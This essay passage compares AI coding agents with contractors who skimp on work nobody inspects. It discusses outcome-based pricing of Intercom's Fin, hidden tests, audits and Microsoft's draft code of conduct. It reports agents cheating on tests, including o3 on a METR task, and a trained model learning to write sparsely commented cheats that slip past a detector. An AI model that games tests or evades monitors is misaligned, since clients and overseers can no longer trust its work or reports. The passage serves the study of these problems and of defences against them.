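Law and custom also do less to protect hidden quality than the vase example suggests. Everyone can see a broken vase, but little besides a mason's conscience keeps him from cutting corners on the parts of a job that nobody inspects. An AI agent would likewise need to care about the unwritten terms when it expects no inspection. This is hard to test because any test is itself an inspection.

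### What an agent cannot lose

A contractor who does bad work may have to pay damages and may lose future jobs. An AI agent has no money or career to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such outside penalties would be difficult to apply to AI, though a designer could build in something like human guilt. The company behind the agent can still lose a lawsuit or a customer, but that affects the agent only if the company changes it.

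The agent also doesn't face some of the pressures that lead contractors to skimp. It can't go bankrupt on a job it priced too low, so the winner's curse can affect only the company that sells its work.

Buyers have a big advantage with agents because they can run the same job again. A software company can order three patches and keep the best, which a homeowner can't do with walls. If a fault appears in 30 percent of runs by chance, all three patches will have it less than 3 percent of the time. But if the fault comes from a consistent tendency, like o3's cheating on one of METR's tasks, all three may have it, and the buyer may take their agreement as a sign of quality.

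Software is also much easier to inspect than a wall. The buyer can read every line of the code and, if she keeps a record, every command the agent ran, without having to dig holes as Olken did. But a reviewer who can see the whole job may still not understand it, and the AI reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' experiment missed much of the cheating on large projects.

### Selling answers at a fixed price

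The company that sells an agent's work has profits, customers and legal duties. If it charges by the token, it resembles a contractor paid for time and materials, because it earns more when the agent takes longer. If it charges a fixed price for each finished job, it earns more when the agent uses less computing.

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from other businesses' customers. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a client pays $0.99 for each "outcome", on top of a monthly plan that includes the first 50. The usual outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom assumes that Fin resolved the problem if the customer is silent for 24 hours.

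This rule works like an acceptance test that Fin's work can pass when the customer gives up. Intercom says it bills for a customer who leaves frustrated without asking for more help. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, Intercom charges nothing. Clients can write their own rules for when Fin should do this.

The example below covers 1,000 conversations, and all its figures except the price are invented. The remaining customers ask for a person, so the seller can't bill for them.

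| | Better model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Customers helped | 700 | 600 |
| Customers who leave without help | 50 | 100 |
| Client pays, at $0.99 each | $742.50 | $693.00 |
| Computing cost | $300.00 | $50.00 |
| Seller keeps | $442.50 | $643.00 |

The seller earns about $200 more with the cheaper AI model. The better one helps 100 more people for an extra $250, or $2.50 each. The client might gladly pay that, but the seller gets only $0.99 for each additional person. The same waste occurs in Hart and colleagues' economic model.

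The terms also give the client some protection. If the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the charge, much as a builder has to repair faults during the defects period. But the deduction doesn't apply if the customer telephones instead or takes her business elsewhere. Intercom also charges only once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks, so it can't bill for extras as a contractor does with change orders.

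Intercom used to charge per resolution, but it now also charges when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff to a person. This is fair if the client wanted Fin to collect information first, but an "outcome" can now leave the customer needing more help. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a much stricter rule, under which clients pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. A buyer who relied on that description would be surprised by the 24-hour rule.

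None of this shows that Intercom skimps on Fin. The company earns nothing from a conversation that Fin plainly fails to resolve, so it has more reason to provide good answers than a seller who charges a flat monthly fee. Its clients can also read the conversations and switch to a rival.

Companies replace expensive models with cheaper ones. The newsletter The Deep View cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models with its own in products such as Excel and Outlook to cut costs. The cheaper model may do those jobs just as well. Someone who pays a flat subscription would have trouble telling whether it does, because the product's name and price stay the same when the model changes.

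### Which remedies carry over

Hidden tests are the easiest remedy to apply to agents. *LEGO-RL* withheld the tests until grading and reversed any changes the agent had made to the test files. It also removed the version history while the agent worked and blocked it from downloading solutions. A building inspector rarely has this much control over a site. But hidden tests only stop an agent from exploiting the tests directly, and they don't reward good work on anything the tests leave out.

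Deep audits can cover some of the rest, and not every job needs one. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and cheating passes 90 percent of the time while honest work passes 50 percent. If an audit always detects cheating and cancels the reward, the developer must audit more than 44 percent of passing attempts for honest work to earn more reward on average in training. If a detected cheat instead earns −4, auditing about 9 percent is enough. Unlike Acea, a developer can impose that penalty without going to court.

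An agent can learn to fool a weak auditor, though. *hacktrace* also trained a model with a penalty from a simple detector based on the words in its code. The model learned to write cheats with few comments, the detector missed nearly all of them, and cheating returned to 46 percent of passing attempts. The audits need to vary, and the developer should keep some checks out of training so that they still measure cheating accurately.

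Penalties alone can also teach an agent to do nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only with penalties completed no tasks in any run. *RLVP* recommends keeping the reward for finishing the task, giving credit for following the rules, and penalising only actions, not omissions. This limits the use of penalties against shading, which often consists of leaving something out. A developer who wants more tests or better documentation would do better to reward them.

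Scoring past performance influences the company that develops an agent more than the agent itself. Acea's contractors improved because they wanted its next contract, and an agent has no such incentive. A buyer can still use scores to choose between agents. It can run each agent on a hundred old jobs and inspect the results closely, which builds up a record much faster than Acea did. The record may become useless when the company releases a new version, so the buyer has to repeat the tests. If the company knows what the buyer scores, it may also train the agent to do well on those measures.

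Retainage has no effect on an agent for the same reason. The nearest equivalent in training is holding back part of the reward until a slower check is complete, such as whether another programmer can change the code easily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would consider a broader measure, rewarding a system that labels photographs on a social network partly for the network's size, advertising revenue and the publicity it gets. A coding agent's reward could similarly depend on how its software performs over the next year. But a year is a long time to wait for a score, and many other things will have affected the result by then.

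A buyer can use ordinary retainage with the company, for example by paying 80 percent when the work passes its tests and the rest after a month of use. This would make cheap, faulty work less profitable if the faults appear within the month.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would change what counts as success for the models it develops itself. A model would have to fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, 2026). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the models would have to treat any violation as a failure, which is meant to address the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Microsoft isn't yet training models on these principles, but it plans to use a revised version from 2027 (Woollacott,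 *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

If training follows the code, an agent would no longer gain by breaking a rule to pass a test. The results from Zhong and colleagues are encouraging, because GPT-5 cheated far less when it could report the problem and quit. The draft also forbids models from hiding information from human auditors, which would make deep audits easier. It probably does less to prevent ordinary shading, since an agent that writes too few tests may not violate any of its rules.

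The rule could also make unfinished work harder to judge. Hennis points out that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as its designers intended. Under the draft, a model must also stop at an agreed point and get new permission before continuing. These are sensible limits on an agent that might do harm, but if the client pays for each new run, the seller gains from every unnecessary stop. The client would have to check whether the agent had a good reason to stop.

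The parallel with contractors is therefore closer for some of the four behaviours than for others, and for two of them the company has a clearer incentive than the agent does.

| Behaviour | Contractor's incentive | Counterpart in an AI agent | Strength of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper materials and workmanship | He keeps what he saves on parts that nobody inspects | The agent writes code that passes but is hard to maintain, or the seller uses a cheaper model | Moderate for the agent, because lack of skill explains some bad code. Strong for the seller's incentive, but there is little evidence that it has lowered quality |
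| Minimal testing | He saves labour on checks that the buyer won't see | The agent stops checking once its work seems likely to pass, and length penalties can reinforce this | Moderate. The incentive is clear in some training, but evidence of its effect is thin |
| Narrow reading of the statement of work | He avoids work that the price doesn't clearly cover | The agent satisfies the test or the wording and misses the purpose | Strong for the conduct, weaker for the motive, because the agent mainly gains a better chance of passing |
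| Change orders and claims | He charges more once the buyer can't easily replace him | The agent stops early, and the seller charges for another run | Weak for the agent, which receives no money. Plausible for a seller that charges per run, but nobody seems to have measured it |
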